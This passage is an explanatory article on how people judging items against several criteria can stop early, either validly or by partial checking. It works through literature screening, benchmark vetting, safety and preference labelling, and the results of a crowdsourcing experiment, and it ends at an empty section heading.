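# Short-circuit evaluation and partial checking when people judge by several criteria

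## What does it mean to short-circuit a judgement with several criteria?

Anyone writing a review of research has to screen papers first. A database search may return thousands, and someone decides whether each one belongs. The screening question often has more than one part. Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2020), in *On the impact of predicate complexity in crowdsourced classification tasks*, give the example of a review that wants only studies of adults aged 65 or over living in Africa. The screener gives one yes or no per paper, but the answer depends on both how old the people in the study were and where they lived.

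A compound judgement is a single verdict on an item that depends on two or more criteria, which are conditions the item either meets or fails. A whole question calls for the compound verdict directly, such as "Does this paper study people aged 65 or over living in Africa?" A part question covers only one criterion, such as "Are the people in the study 65 or over?" If a screener answers yes to the whole question, we can't tell from her answer whether she looked up both facts or saw the word "elderly" in the title and went no further.

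The correct verdict depends on the rule that joins the criteria. The screening task has an AND rule, so a paper qualifies only if it meets every criterion. Under an OR rule, meeting one is enough. Other rules require at least m of n criteria, with AND (m = n) and OR (m = 1) as the extreme cases. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a project that collects hard questions for testing AI models, uses a rule of this form as one of its conditions. Five models try each question, and the project accepts it only if at most three answer correctly, which means at least two must fail.

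### Short-circuit evaluation in programming

Programming languages contain an exact version of stopping early. In short-circuit evaluation, which Bergstra, Ponse and Staudt (2018), in *Propositional logic with short-circuit evaluation*, study as a branch of logic, the computer works out the second part of an "and" or an "or" only when the first part leaves the result open. The idea goes back to the computer scientist John McCarthy and his programming language LISP. McCarthy (1960), in *Recursive Functions of Symbolic Expressions and Their Computation by Machine, Part I*, defined "p and q" as "if p then q, otherwise false", and "p or q" as "if p then true, otherwise q". He had come to conditional expressions of this kind through a chess program, as he recalled in *History of Lisp* (1979): his first attempt at an "if" function computed both possible results before choosing one, and he wanted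 an "if" that computed only the result it needed. In a modern language such as Python, the screening task looks like this:

```
over_65(paper) and in_africa(paper)  # if over_65 is False, in_africa never runs
over_65(paper) or in_africa(paper)   # if over_65 is True, in_africa never runs
```

The program skips a check only when the result couldn't change the answer. If `over_65` returns true in the first line, the program must still run `in_africa`, because "and" in the language requires both to be true. A human reader can stop after the first criterion even when the second could change the answer.

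### Four ways to reach the verdict

A person could answer the same question in at least four ways. They could check every criterion and combine the results. They could stop as soon as the criteria already checked settle the verdict, which is a valid short-circuit and matches what the program does. They could give a verdict while an unchecked criterion could still change it, which is partial checking. Or they could form an overall impression of the paper and answer from that, without checking any criterion separately. Ramírez and colleagues suggested that crowd workers (people paid small sums for small online tasks) might short-circuit or concentrate on the simpler criteria, but said this needed further exploration.

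Suppose the next paper on the screener's list reports a trial of balance exercises with people aged 70 to 85 in Portuguese care homes. The title mentions "older adults", and the country appears only in the methods section. The right answer is no, because this is a near-miss item, one that meets every criterion of an AND rule except one.

The screener who checks everything notes that the age fits, finds Portugal in the methods section, and answers no.

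The screener who short-circuits validly also answers no, but how much she has to read depends on which criterion she checks first. If she starts with the country, she can stop there, because the paper fails whatever the participants' ages. If she starts with age, she finds that the paper passes and has to read on until she finds the country. The order doesn't change the verdict, at least when every criterion has an answer. But McCarthy noticed that when p is false and q is undefined, "p and q" is false while "q and p" has no value. Similarly, if an abstract describes a study of schoolchildren and never says where it took place, a screener who starts with age can reject the paper at once, but one who insists on starting with the country can't reach a verdict.

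Partial checking can lead people to accept a near-miss, an item that meets some of the criteria but not all of them. For example, a screener reads "older adults" in a paper's title, assumes the paper fits the rule, and answers yes. She is right that the people in the trial were over 65, but the paper fails another criterion. Her answer is a false accept, which means an item is labelled as meeting the rule when it does not.

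Another screener might habitually check only the country. When he answers no to the Portuguese paper, he is correct, and his short-circuit is valid because the country alone was enough to decide. His habit becomes partial checking only when he says yes to a paper about Africa without checking age. So "valid" and "partial" describe stopping at a particular point on a particular item, and the same habit can produce both.

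When the screener judges by overall impression, her answer is harder to predict, because she never applies the rule criterion by criterion. She skims the whole paper, including the methods section, and gets a feeling about whether it belongs. She wrongly says yes if the words about ageing and falls make the stronger impression, but says no if she notices "Portuguese". She may still have taken in both facts, as a practised reader might, so a verdict reached this way need not be careless.

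Checking every criterion and short-circuiting validly therefore always give the same verdict, provided that the individual checks are right. Partial checking gives the wrong verdict on the Portuguese paper when the screener checks only age, and an overall impression may also get it wrong. A screener who checks every criterion but misreads the country also produces a false accept, and the label alone doesn't show whether a screener misread the country or never checked it.

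### The safe place to stop reverses under an OR rule

If the review instead accepts papers on people aged 65 or over, people living in Africa, or both, the Portuguese paper qualifies, and the screener was justified in saying yes as soon as she read "older adults". But she wrongly excludes a paper about young adults in Kenya if she sees that it fails the age criterion and answers no without checking the country.

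The table follows a screener who always checks age and nothing else.

| Paper | Her answer | Right answer under AND | Right answer under OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older adults in Kenya | yes | yes | yes |
| Older adults in Portugal | yes | no (false accept) | yes |
| Young adults in Kenya | no | no | yes (missed case) |
| Young adults in Portugal | no | no | no |

Her answers are the same under both rules, and under each rule exactly one kind of paper defeats her. Under AND, a failure is a safe place to stop, and a yes requires a look at everything. Under OR, a success is a safe place to stop, and it is the no that requires a look at everything. (She could also go wrong in the opposite direction, say by passing a paper on age, losing patience and answering no. That is partial checking too, and under an AND rule it loses papers that qualify. The errors in the table arise when someone lets the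 criteria they have checked stand in for the rest.)

The reversal follows from one of De Morgan's laws, by which "not (x and y)" is equivalent to "(not x) or (not y)". Bergstra and colleagues note that the law also holds for the short-circuit versions of the connectives. Any AND rule for letting items in is therefore an OR rule for keeping them out. Reviewers used both forms when vetting questions for *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark with image-based questions. To include a question, they had to identify a single correct answer, confirm that the images were of the right type and find the question solvable. Duplicate images, images of the wrong type, or one reviewer's judgement that the question was unsolvable was enough to reject it.

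Counting shows when it is safe to stop checking an "at least m of n" rule. In the Leipzig project, two failed attempts by different models are enough to satisfy the difficulty rule, and four correct answers rule it out. Until then, the remaining models could still change the result.

Two standard measures, precision and recall, separate the two kinds of error. Precision is the share of accepted items that meet the rule, and false accepts lower it. Recall is the share of qualifying items that the rater accepted, and missed cases lower it. In a set of 100 papers, say 40 are on older adults in Africa and 20 are of each of the other three kinds in the table. The screener who checks only age accepts 60 papers. Under the AND rule, 40 of those qualify and she misses none, so her precision is 0.67 and her recall is 1. Under the OR rule, all 60 qualify but she misses another 20, so her precision is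 1 and her recall is 0.75.

F1 combines the two measures into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

She scores 0.80 under AND and 0.86 under OR. Ramírez and colleagues used F1 to score their crowd workers' combined labels. F1 weights precision and recall equally, which is convenient for comparing task designs, but readers can't tell from an F1 score alone whether the raters included too much or excluded too much.

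### Compound labels in AI work

AI developers collect large numbers of verdicts like the screener's to train or evaluate systems. A human label is a person's recorded judgement about an item, collected for this purpose.

The clearest AND rules come from vetting benchmark questions. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rechecked the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of difficult questions from many fields. A question entered the "gold" set only if reviewers found nothing wrong with the problem, nothing wrong with the reference answer and no high-risk ambiguity. Only 668 questions passed without changes. A clearly worded question with a wrong answer key fails only one of these criteria, but the failure is easy to miss because a reader can judge the wording far more quickly than the answer. Reviewers recorded separate judgements on the problem, the answer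 and the worked solution, which would be lost if they only marked each question "good" or "bad".

Safety labels tend to follow an OR rule. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has twelve categories of hazard, from violent crime to unqualified medical or legal advice. Under its guidelines, annotators decide whether a response is unacceptable in any category but don't have to decide which, so one clear violation is enough to settle the label. A response is acceptable only if it violates none of the twelve. According to the guidelines, a response may violate a different category from the one its prompt was meant to test. An annotator who considered only the prompt's own category could miss such a violation.

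Some categories also contain an AND rule. A response counts as defamation only if it is verifiably false and likely to injure the reputation of a living person. An annotator who doesn't check whether a damaging statement about a politician is true will label some acceptable responses as violations. So when an annotator moves from the list of hazards to the definition of one of them, the point at which it is safe to stop can change.

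Automated classifiers also combine several criteria into one verdict. The model gpt-oss-safeguard classifies text by a policy the user supplies. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* includes a template in which the model uses definitions, descriptions of violating and safe content, and examples to produce a single character, 0 or 1. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, the company began work on the internal version of the tool by rewarding a model for matching correct human judgements on policy-labelling tasks.

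The criteria are least clear in preference comparisons, where a labeller sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. More than 6,400 annotators contributed to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset of such choices. Three to five of them judged each pair, and each justified their choice in a sentence or two. "Better" can cover several criteria. An analysis of annotators' justifications in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a predecessor of that dataset, looked for five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Sometimes the question doesn't make clear that it involves several criteria. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that "high quality" can stand for "accurate", "complete" and "clearly written", and that annotators may interpret such broad terms differently.

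In a comparison of this kind, the criteria usually trade off against each other, so neither an AND rule nor an OR rule applies. In a study for *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025), crowd workers had to choose between two answers by giving equal weight to helpfulness and suitable length, and were warned that the two might conflict. An answer that loses on length can still win overall by being more helpful. A worker can safely stop only when one answer's lead is too large for the remaining criteria to overturn, which seldom happens after the first of two equally weighted criteria. A worker who chooses after checking only length is therefore almost always checking partially rather than short-circuiting.

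Developers commonly use these choices to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. In the standard form, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out, the difference between two scores gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

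Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to fit people's choices. The developers then fine-tune a language model to produce answers that score highly. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) describes each choice as a single binary label, a 0 or a 1 that records which answer the labeller preferred. A 1 from someone who weighed both criteria has the same effect on the scores as a 1 from someone who looked only at length.

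## When is stopping early harmless, and when does it spoil the label?

A valid short-circuit never changes the verdict, so a screener who uses one can choose the order of her checks purely to save time. Under an AND rule, only the items that pass the first check need the second. Say criterion A takes c_A seconds to check and a share p_A of items pass it, and likewise for criterion B. Her average time per item is then:

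A first: c_A + p_A × c_B

B first: c_B + p_B × c_A

Starting with A is quicker when the first sum is the smaller one. Moving the terms in c_A to one side and those in c_B to the other turns this condition into c_A × (1 − p_B) < c_B × (1 − p_A), which is the same as:

c_A / (1 − p_A) < c_B / (1 − p_B)

The best first check is the one that takes the least time per rejection, which is the time the check takes divided by the share of items that fail it (1 minus the pass rate). This is sometimes the slower check. A 10-second check that 95 per cent of papers pass takes 200 seconds per rejection, while a 40-second check that half the papers fail takes only 80. Starting with the 40-second check takes 45 seconds per paper on average, against 48 for the other order.

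The same comparison gives the best order for longer lists if the criteria are independent, meaning that whether an item passes one has no bearing on whether it passes another. Swapping two neighbouring criteria doesn't affect the checks before them, or the checks after them, because the screener reaches those later checks only if the item passes both. So the swap saves time whenever the criterion with the higher ratio comes first, and repeating such swaps sorts the list from the lowest ratio to the highest.

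*Time-critical testing and search problems* (Agnetis, Hermans and colleagues, 2021) credits this rule to Mitten and Boothroyd in 1960 and Kadane in 1969, who found it independently. *Predicate Migration* (Hellerstein and Stonebraker, 1993) applied it to database searches by sorting the conditions of a search by (pass rate − 1) / cost, which gives the same order. One test search looked for satellite maps from a particular week and channel with more than 1 per cent snow cover, which the program could measure only by analysing the image. The search took over 20 minutes with the conditions unsorted and about 3 seconds with them sorted.

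Under an OR rule, one success ends the search, so the ratio used to order the checks becomes cost divided by pass rate, as Ünlüyurt (2025) explains in the review *Sequential testing problem*. For an "at least m of n" rule, the best next check is one near the front of both the AND and OR orders.

The rule assumes that checks are free of mistakes and that each takes a fixed amount of effort, but neither is quite true of people. A screener who reads the methods section to find the participants' ages may notice the country on the way, so the second check takes almost no extra effort. Krivosheev, Casati and Benatallah (2018), in *Crowd-based Multi-Predicate Screening of Papers in Literature Reviews*, adapted the idea to crowd workers who sometimes make mistakes. For each paper, their method estimates how many more votes it would take to exclude the paper on each criterion and how likely those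 votes are. Workers then vote on the criterion with the best chance of excluding the paper per vote needed. A simpler version, which puts all the remaining papers through one criterion at a time, saved about 20 per cent in simulations compared with asking about every criterion.

Language models now do this kind of filtering too, with a separate call for each criterion. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Larch* that this is difficult because nobody knows the pass rates in advance. Their best system learns to predict how likely each document is to pass each criterion. It cut the cost of the model calls by 6 to 30 per cent compared with earlier methods.

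### Time saved and errors made

In the earlier set of 100 papers, 40 meet both criteria, 20 meet only the age criterion, 20 meet only the country criterion, and 20 meet neither. Suppose that checking age, the easier criterion, takes 10 seconds and checking country takes 40. These times are hypothetical, though Ramírez and colleagues measured how long real crowd workers took. Sixty papers pass on age, so a valid short-circuit that starts with age takes an average of 10 + 0.6 × 40 = 34 seconds per paper.

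| Way of checking | Seconds per paper | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both criteria, always | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Valid short-circuit, hard first | 46 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Valid short-circuit, easy first | 34 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Easy criterion only | 10 | 80% | 67% | 100% |

Over the whole set, the easy-first short-circuit saves 1,600 seconds compared with checking everything and causes no errors. Dropping the country check altogether saves another 2,400 seconds but produces 20 false accepts, one for every two minutes saved. For the other 40 papers that pass on age, the country check would only have confirmed that they qualify, but the screener can't know which papers those are without doing it.

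Checking only age does more damage when acceptable papers are rare. If 20 in 100 qualify and the other 80 split equally between the three remaining kinds, it gives 73 per cent accuracy and 43 per cent precision. Even 20 in 100 is high for a literature review. Krivosheev and colleagues describe searches that return hundreds or thousands of papers, of which a few dozen are kept. With 40 qualifying papers in 1,000 and the rest split equally, the screener accepts 360 papers, of which only 40 qualify, so her precision is 11 per cent. Her accuracy is still 68 per cent, because she correctly rejects the 640 papers that fail on age. Her recall is 100 per cent in both cases, so her labels could still suit a team that mainly wants to avoid missing papers.

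### Answers that go missing

A valid short-circuit gives the right verdict but loses information about the criteria left unchecked. An older edition of the handbook of Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, recommends that reviewers assess the criteria in order of importance and use the first "no" as the main reason for exclusion. They need not assess the rest. The standards in Cochrane's *Selecting studies to include in the review* require at least one explicit reason for each study on the list of exclusions. One reason is enough to justify excluding a study, but readers can't work out from these reasons how many studies fail each criterion.

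In the set of 100 papers, a screener who checks age first rejects 40 papers on age and 20 on country. Her list of reasons makes age look twice as restrictive as country, but 40 papers fail each criterion. She checked the country of only 60 papers, and 40 of those passed, so the pass rate for country appears to be 67 per cent instead of 60. If someone later fills in the blanks as failures, the apparent rate drops to 40 per cent. If the review widens its scope to all ages, she has to reopen the 40 papers she rejected on age to find the 20 that now qualify.

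Statisticians call these answers "missing at random", a confusing name which means that the gaps depend only on answers the screener did record. The answers don't meet the stricter condition, "missing completely at random", because whether the country is blank depends on the participants' age. A statistical model can sometimes make up for such gaps, but only with assumptions about the cases nobody checked. Fully checking a random sample of the early rejections is a more direct remedy.

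Ignoring skipped answers can reverse a finding. Zhang and Chen (2024), in *A Note on Ising Network Analysis with Missing Data*, reanalysed a survey of about 43,000 American adults that covered nine symptoms of depression. People who reported neither of the first two, low mood and loss of interest, skipped the other seven, which left about 68 per cent of the answers to those seven missing. Among people with complete answers, low mood and loss of interest seemed to be negatively linked. When Zhang and Chen used all the recorded answers, the link was positive. The negative link came from the selection, because nearly everyone with complete answers had at least one of the two symptoms, so those without low mood had almost always lost interest. Analysing only the complete cases also gave a negative link in data simulated with a positive one.

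Filling the gaps with zeros can also make criteria look more closely linked than they are. In *The Network Structure of Symptoms of the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual*, skipped questions left 49 per cent of the data missing, and the researchers counted every symptom that nobody had asked about as absent. They acknowledged that this may have created artificially strong links between symptoms of the same diagnosis. Labels would have the same problem if blanks after the first failure were recorded as "no", because every paper that passed on country would also seem to pass on age.

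### Why more raters may not help

Projects often collect several labels per item and use the majority label. The classic argument for this is Condorcet's jury theorem, from the late eighteenth century. As Krivosheev and colleagues summarise it, larger juries are more accurate if each juror is wrong less than half the time and the votes are independent. Partial checking can make each labeller wrong more often and make the votes less independent.

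Suppose that a share q of raters check only the easy criterion, and that the rest make no mistakes. On a near-miss paper that fails only on country, a randomly chosen rater is wrong with probability q. A majority of three is wrong if exactly two of them are wrong, which has probability 3q²(1 − q), or if all three are, which has probability q³. Adding the two gives:

P(majority wrong) = 3q² − 2q³

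At q = 0.6, a majority of three votes is wrong 65 per cent of the time and a majority of five 68 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for a single rater. Voting helps when partial checkers are a minority. At q = 0.3, a majority of three is wrong 22 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for a single rater.

A project manager who looks only at averages may miss this problem. Only 20 of the 100 papers are near-misses of this kind, so at q = 0.6 the average rater is wrong on 12 per cent of the set, well below Condorcet's limit of one half. But the errors all fall on the same 20 papers, so they aren't independent across the set. The majority verdict of three raters is wrong on 13 per cent of papers, which is slightly worse than one rater's result and takes three times as many labels.

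Measuring agreement between raters doesn't reveal these errors either. At q = 0.6, two raters agree on all of the other 80 papers and about half of the near-misses, so they agree on 90 per cent overall. If q rises to 0.9, agreement rises to 96 per cent, but the majority is then wrong on 97 per cent of the near-misses.

*In Search of Ambiguity* (2021), a paper on writing clearer instructions for crowd workers, notes that when workers share a systematic bias, combining their labels can amplify it. More elaborate methods of combining labels may have the same problem. Some give more weight to workers who seem more accurate, but estimate that accuracy from the labels themselves. If most workers check only the easy criterion, such a method can give them more weight than the careful workers, because the careful workers disagree with the majority more often.

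### How errors add up when part answers are combined

A project can instead ask a separate question about each criterion and combine the answers using the rule. This makes it harder to skip a criterion, but each extra answer is another chance to make an honest mistake.

Suppose a safety label combines three hazard categories with an OR rule, so a violation in any one makes a response unsafe, and for each category annotators wrongly report a violation in 5 per cent of harmless responses. If the mistakes are independent, a harmless response passes all three checks with probability 0.95³, or about 0.86, so about 14 per cent of harmless responses are wrongly labelled unsafe.

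Under an AND rule, acceptable items are the most likely to be mislabelled. With five criteria, each judged with 95 per cent accuracy, an acceptable paper is accepted with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. Krivosheev and colleagues describe how such losses build up when a crowd checks the criteria in turn. Workers may wrongly exclude a paper on the first criterion, or pass it there and wrongly exclude it on a later one. Valid short-circuiting doesn't reduce these losses, because raters have to check an acceptable paper against all five criteria before they can accept it.

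But false accepts become rare. A near-miss paper gets in only if raters wrongly pass it on the criterion it fails and correctly pass it on the other four, which happens about 4 per cent of the time (0.05 × 0.95⁴). Combining part answers under an AND rule therefore tends to reject good papers, unlike checking only the easy criterion, which tends to accept bad ones.

Which mistake is worse depends on what the labels are for. In their simulations, Krivosheev and colleagues counted wrongly excluding a paper as five times as harmful as wrongly including one, because the people writing the review can still remove a wrongly included paper later. At that ratio, it makes sense to exclude a paper only if it is at least 83 per cent likely to fail the rule. A project can apply a threshold like this only if it keeps probabilities for the part answers instead of reducing each one to yes or no before combining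 them.

The 77 per cent also depends on mistakes being independent, which is close to the worst case. If no two of the five checks ever go wrong on the same paper, only 75 per cent of acceptable papers pass all five. If the checks always go wrong together, perhaps because some abstracts are very badly written, 95 per cent pass.

### Why correlated criteria hide partial checking

Age and country aren't quite independent in the set of 100 papers. Of the 60 papers that pass on age, 67 per cent also pass on country, compared with 50 per cent of the 40 that fail on age. With two criteria, this doesn't affect the ordering rule, because the average time depends only on the pass rate of whichever check comes first. With three or more, it can change the best order. *Opportunistic Content Search of Smartphone Photos* (2011) describes a search system that accounts for this by using each criterion's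 pass rate among items that passed the earlier checks. The resulting order is usually, but not always, the best. Ünlüyurt reports that finding the best order for dependent tests is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

Correlation matters much more for the screener who checks only age. Her precision is the share of papers passing on age that also pass on country, so it rises as the two criteria become more correlated. In every row of the table below, 60 of 100 papers pass each criterion, and only the overlap changes.

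| Meet both | Only easy | Only hard | Neither | Correlation | Accuracy, easy only | Precision, easy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 0 | −0.67 | 60% | 33% |
| 36 | 24 | 24 | 16 | 0 | 76% | 60% |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0.17 | 80% | 67% |
| 55 | 5 | 5 | 35 | 0.79 | 95% | 92% |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

An easy-first short-circuit takes 34 seconds per paper in every row, while checking only age takes 10, which saves the screener 24 seconds. When the correlation is perfect, she gets no labels wrong, and nobody could tell from them that she never looked up a country. At 0.79 she makes some errors, but few enough that someone who audits 20 of her labels, drawn at random from a large batch, has a 36 per cent chance of finding none. With the original mix of papers, that chance is about 1 per cent.

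Her accuracy therefore depends partly on the mix of papers she receives. If she moves from a batch with a correlation of 0.79 to one where the criteria are independent, her accuracy falls from 95 to 76 per cent, even though she works exactly as before. Searching a different database could cause such a change, and so could training an AI system in a way that improves its answers only on the easy criterion.

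## What did the crowdsourcing experiment behind the hypothesis find?

Ramírez and colleagues ran an experiment to find out whether people who set tasks for crowd workers should ask a whole question or split it into part questions. They mainly wanted to know which gave better labels, but they also recorded how long the workers took, and those times prompted the hypothesis that workers take these shortcuts.

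They collected 8,250 judgements from 1,185 workers on Toloka, the crowdsourcing platform of the Russian company Yandex. The workers read texts from five datasets, each with an AND rule that joined two criteria:

- Exergames: abstracts of research papers. Does the study use an exergame (a video game that involves physical exercise), and does it use virtual reality for physical training?
- Inequality: abstracts that might belong in a review of economic inequalities among older adults.
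- Amazon: product reviews. Is the product a book, and is the review negative?
- Moderation: comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which earlier workers had labelled for personal attacks.
- Verification: the work of other crowd workers, who had judged whether a document was relevant to a question and highlighted a passage in support. Is the judgement correct, and is the passage correct?

The Verification material came from earlier work by the same group, which Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) describe in *Crowdsourced dataset to study the generation and impact of text highlighting*. One of the original questions was whether a paper reported a study involving adults over 60.

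All the texts were more than 230 words long, because splitting the question had not helped with shorter texts in a pilot. A server assigned workers in turn, each to only one version of the task: the whole question, both part questions about the same text, or just one part question. Three workers judged each text, and the majority answer became its label. Ramírez and colleagues also combined the majority answers of the two groups who saw one part question each. These workers could not skip a criterion, since they had only one to check.

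The main task had 100 texts per dataset. In the 60-40 mix, about 40 texts met both criteria and 60 did not. The researchers tried to divide the 60 equally between texts that failed only the first criterion, only the second, and both. This is the same mix as the 100 papers in the earlier calculations. For Exergames and Inequality, they also ran an 80-20 mix, in which about 20 texts met both criteria.

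### Would the quality checks have caught a partial checker?

Workers first had to get everything right on a training page of three texts. They then judged up to 18 texts, three to a page. Of the 100 texts in each dataset, 34 were control items. Workers had to keep their accuracy at 76 per cent or more, or at 100 per cent for Amazon, where workers in an earlier study had done very well.

Ramírez and colleagues did not estimate how a partial checker would fare under these rules, but the mix of control items allows a rough estimate. About 30 per cent of the control items met both criteria. If the other 70 per cent split evenly between the three ways of failing, about 23 per cent met the easy criterion and failed only the hard one. A worker who checked only the easy criterion, and never made a mistake about it, would get only those items wrong and score about 77 per cent, barely above the threshold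 for four of the five datasets. For example, 34 control items could consist of 10 acceptable texts and 8 of each failing kind. The worker would get 26 right, or 76.5 per cent, and one more mistake would put her below the threshold.

No worker met all 34 control items, though. The average worker gave about seven judgements and so probably met two or three control items. With so few, a threshold of 76 per cent allows no mistakes, because one error in four gives 75 per cent. A worker can get one wrong and still pass only after meeting at least five. A perfect easy-only checker has a 59 per cent chance of getting two control items right and a 35 per cent chance of getting four right. She also has to pass the training page, and her chance of doing so is 44 per cent if the page has one acceptable text and two unacceptable ones.

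So about a quarter of such workers would pass the training page and two control items. The checks would remove many partial checkers, but mostly by chance, and they would be less effective against someone who read carefully during training and relaxed afterwards. The 100 per cent threshold for Amazon was stricter for workers who stayed longer, because it allowed no mistakes.

The checks did not guarantee accurate work. Outside Amazon, the median worker on the whole question labelled 67 per cent of texts correctly, below the threshold. That may partly be because workers judged so few texts. Someone who made one mistake on a single page of three texts and then left would score 67 per cent.

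### Splitting the question helped in some datasets

The table gives the F1 scores of the majority labels.

| Task | Exergames 60-40 | Exergames 80-20 | Inequality 60-40 | Inequality 80-20 | Amazon 60-40 | Moderation 60-40 | Verification 60-40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole question | 0.600 | 0.571 | 0.691 | 0.476 | 0.909 | 0.697 | 0.674 |
| Both parts together | 0.583 | 0.696 | 0.781 | 0.606 | 0.889 | 0.825 | 0.707 |
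| Separate tasks, combined | 0.656 | 0.629 | 0.698 | 0.435 | 0.947 | 0.642 | 0.619 |
| First part only | 0.819 | 0.817 | 0.744 | 0.595 | 0.981 | 0.838 | 0.889 |
| Second part only | 0.881 | 0.853 | 0.887 | 0.942 | 0.926 | 0.719 | 0.776 |

Asking both parts together beat the whole question in three of the five datasets at the 60-40 mix and in both datasets at 80-20. At 60-40, separate tasks did worse than the whole question in Moderation and Verification and better in the other three. Ramírez and colleagues count only two improvements, perhaps because the gain in Inequality is 0.007. They also write that separate tasks fell behind at 80-20, but this happened only in Inequality, not in Exergames.

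Some of these differences are too small to mean much. In a dataset with about 40 acceptable texts, correcting one label raises F1 by roughly 0.01 to 0.02. The gain of 0.007 is smaller than that, and the losses from asking both parts together in Exergames and Amazon are equivalent to changing one or two labels. The table has no error bars. The gains in Moderation (0.128) and Inequality (0.090) are more convincing, especially as individual workers were also significantly more accurate in those two datasets when they answered both part questions.

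Single-part questions score much better than the whole question, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because F1 rises with the share of texts that qualify. A labeller who is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not a text qualifies, scores 0.83 if 60 per cent of the texts qualify, 0.76 if 40 per cent do and 0.62 if 20 per cent do. With an even split at the 60-40 mix, 60 per cent of texts meet each criterion, but only 40 per cent meet both. This difference in shares therefore explains some of the reported advantage of single-part questions, which reaches 47 per cent. A change in the share also explains some of the whole question's fall in Inequality between the two mixes.

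Verification is a real example of errors adding up when answers to the parts of a question are combined. Both single-question groups scored higher than the whole-question group, but their combined labels scored lower.

### Do the labels look like the work of partial checkers?

With an even split, workers who all checked the same single criterion perfectly would score 0.80 at the 60-40 mix, like the screener who checked only age. Workers given the whole question scored 0.909 in Amazon, so they can't generally have ignored one of the criteria. In Exergames, Moderation and Verification, they scored between 0.60 and 0.70. To score that low, workers must have made mistakes other than skipping a criterion. The Exergames labels were hardly better than accepting every text, which would score 0.57.

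Ordinary mistakes, rather than skipped criteria, could also explain the low scores. Nobody could skip a criterion in the separate tasks, but the combined labels for Moderation and Verification were even worse than those from the whole question.

At first sight, the Inequality texts fit the idea of partial checking better. Ramírez and colleagues report that 44 per cent of them met the first criterion at the 60-40 mix and 20 per cent at 80-20. About 40 and 20 per cent, respectively, met both criteria, so almost every text that met the first also met the second. A worker who checked only the first criterion would therefore have got nearly all the labels right.

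But the second criterion seems to have been easier, because workers who saw only that question scored 0.887 and 0.942. If half the texts that failed the first criterion met the second, someone who checked the second perfectly and ignored the first would score about 0.74 at 60-40 and 0.50 at 80-20. Scores for the whole question were close to this, at 0.691 and 0.476. However, scores for separate tasks were similar, at 0.698 and 0.435, even though those workers could not skip a criterion.

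### Simulated workers who cannot skip

Ramírez and colleagues used simulations to explore more situations than they could test with real workers. They drew each simulated worker's accuracy at random from a chosen distribution and varied the number of criteria, the pass rates and the number of votes per text. With two equally difficult criteria, asking the whole question at once gave a better F1 score than splitting it, though the gap narrowed as workers became more accurate. Splitting did better when there were more criteria, and generally when the criteria differed in both difficulty and pass rate. It also tended to do better when precision mattered much more than recall.

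In these runs, simulated workers had no extra difficulty with a whole question. The researchers could add a penalty that made workers less accurate on whole questions, and as it grew, the answers approached random guessing. But simulated workers don't check criteria in any order and can't stop early, so the penalty adds random mistakes rather than the false accepts that partial checking produces. The simulations can help someone choose between task designs, but they don't test whether real workers take shortcuts.

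### The argument from time

The evidence for shortcuts is decision time, the time a worker spent on each text. The median for the whole question ranged from 23 seconds in Exergames to 34 seconds in Amazon at the 60-40 mix. Workers who answered both part questions together took significantly longer in every dataset, with medians between 37 and 54 seconds, which isn't surprising because they had to give two answers.

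The times for single-part questions are harder to explain, because one part sometimes took longer than the whole question. In Verification, workers took a median of 23.4 seconds on the whole question, about 10 seconds on one part (56 per cent less) and about 36 on the other (55 per cent more). In Amazon, the whole question took 33.9 seconds and the parts took about 20 and 41. In Inequality, the whole question took 26 seconds and one part took about 34.

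Checking two criteria on every text shouldn't take less time than checking only one of them. Ramírez and colleagues took the workers' times as a sign that they may short-circuit or focus on the simpler criteria, but added that the behaviour "requires further exploration". Focusing on the simpler criteria would harm the labels, but short-circuiting would not.

The table uses the times for the individual parts to predict how long each way of checking should take. It covers the two datasets in which one part was significantly faster than the whole question and the other was significantly slower.

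| Way of checking | Verification | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Both criteria, always | 36–47 s | 41–61 s |
| Valid short-circuit, easy first | 26–32 s | 33–45 s |
| Easy criterion only | 10 s | 20 s |
| Median for the whole question | 23 s | 34 s |

The higher figure in each range is the sum of the two part times, which assumes the worker reads the text afresh for each criterion. The lower figure assumes that all the work on the easy question also helps with the hard one. In Verification, the hard check then adds only 26 seconds to the first 10. The short-circuit figures assume an even split, so 60 per cent of texts pass the easy check and still need the hard one. The higher short-circuit figure for Verification is therefore 10.3 + 0.6 × 36.2 = 32 seconds.

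In both datasets, workers seem to have answered too quickly to have checked both criteria every time, even if they read each text only once. The Amazon times fit a valid short-circuit well. In Verification, the whole question took slightly less time than a valid short-circuit should, but more than twice as long as checking only the easy criterion. Taken at face value, this means that workers made the hard check on 36 to 50 per cent of texts, when 60 per cent needed it, and so checked some texts properly and others only partially.

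### Why the times don't settle the matter

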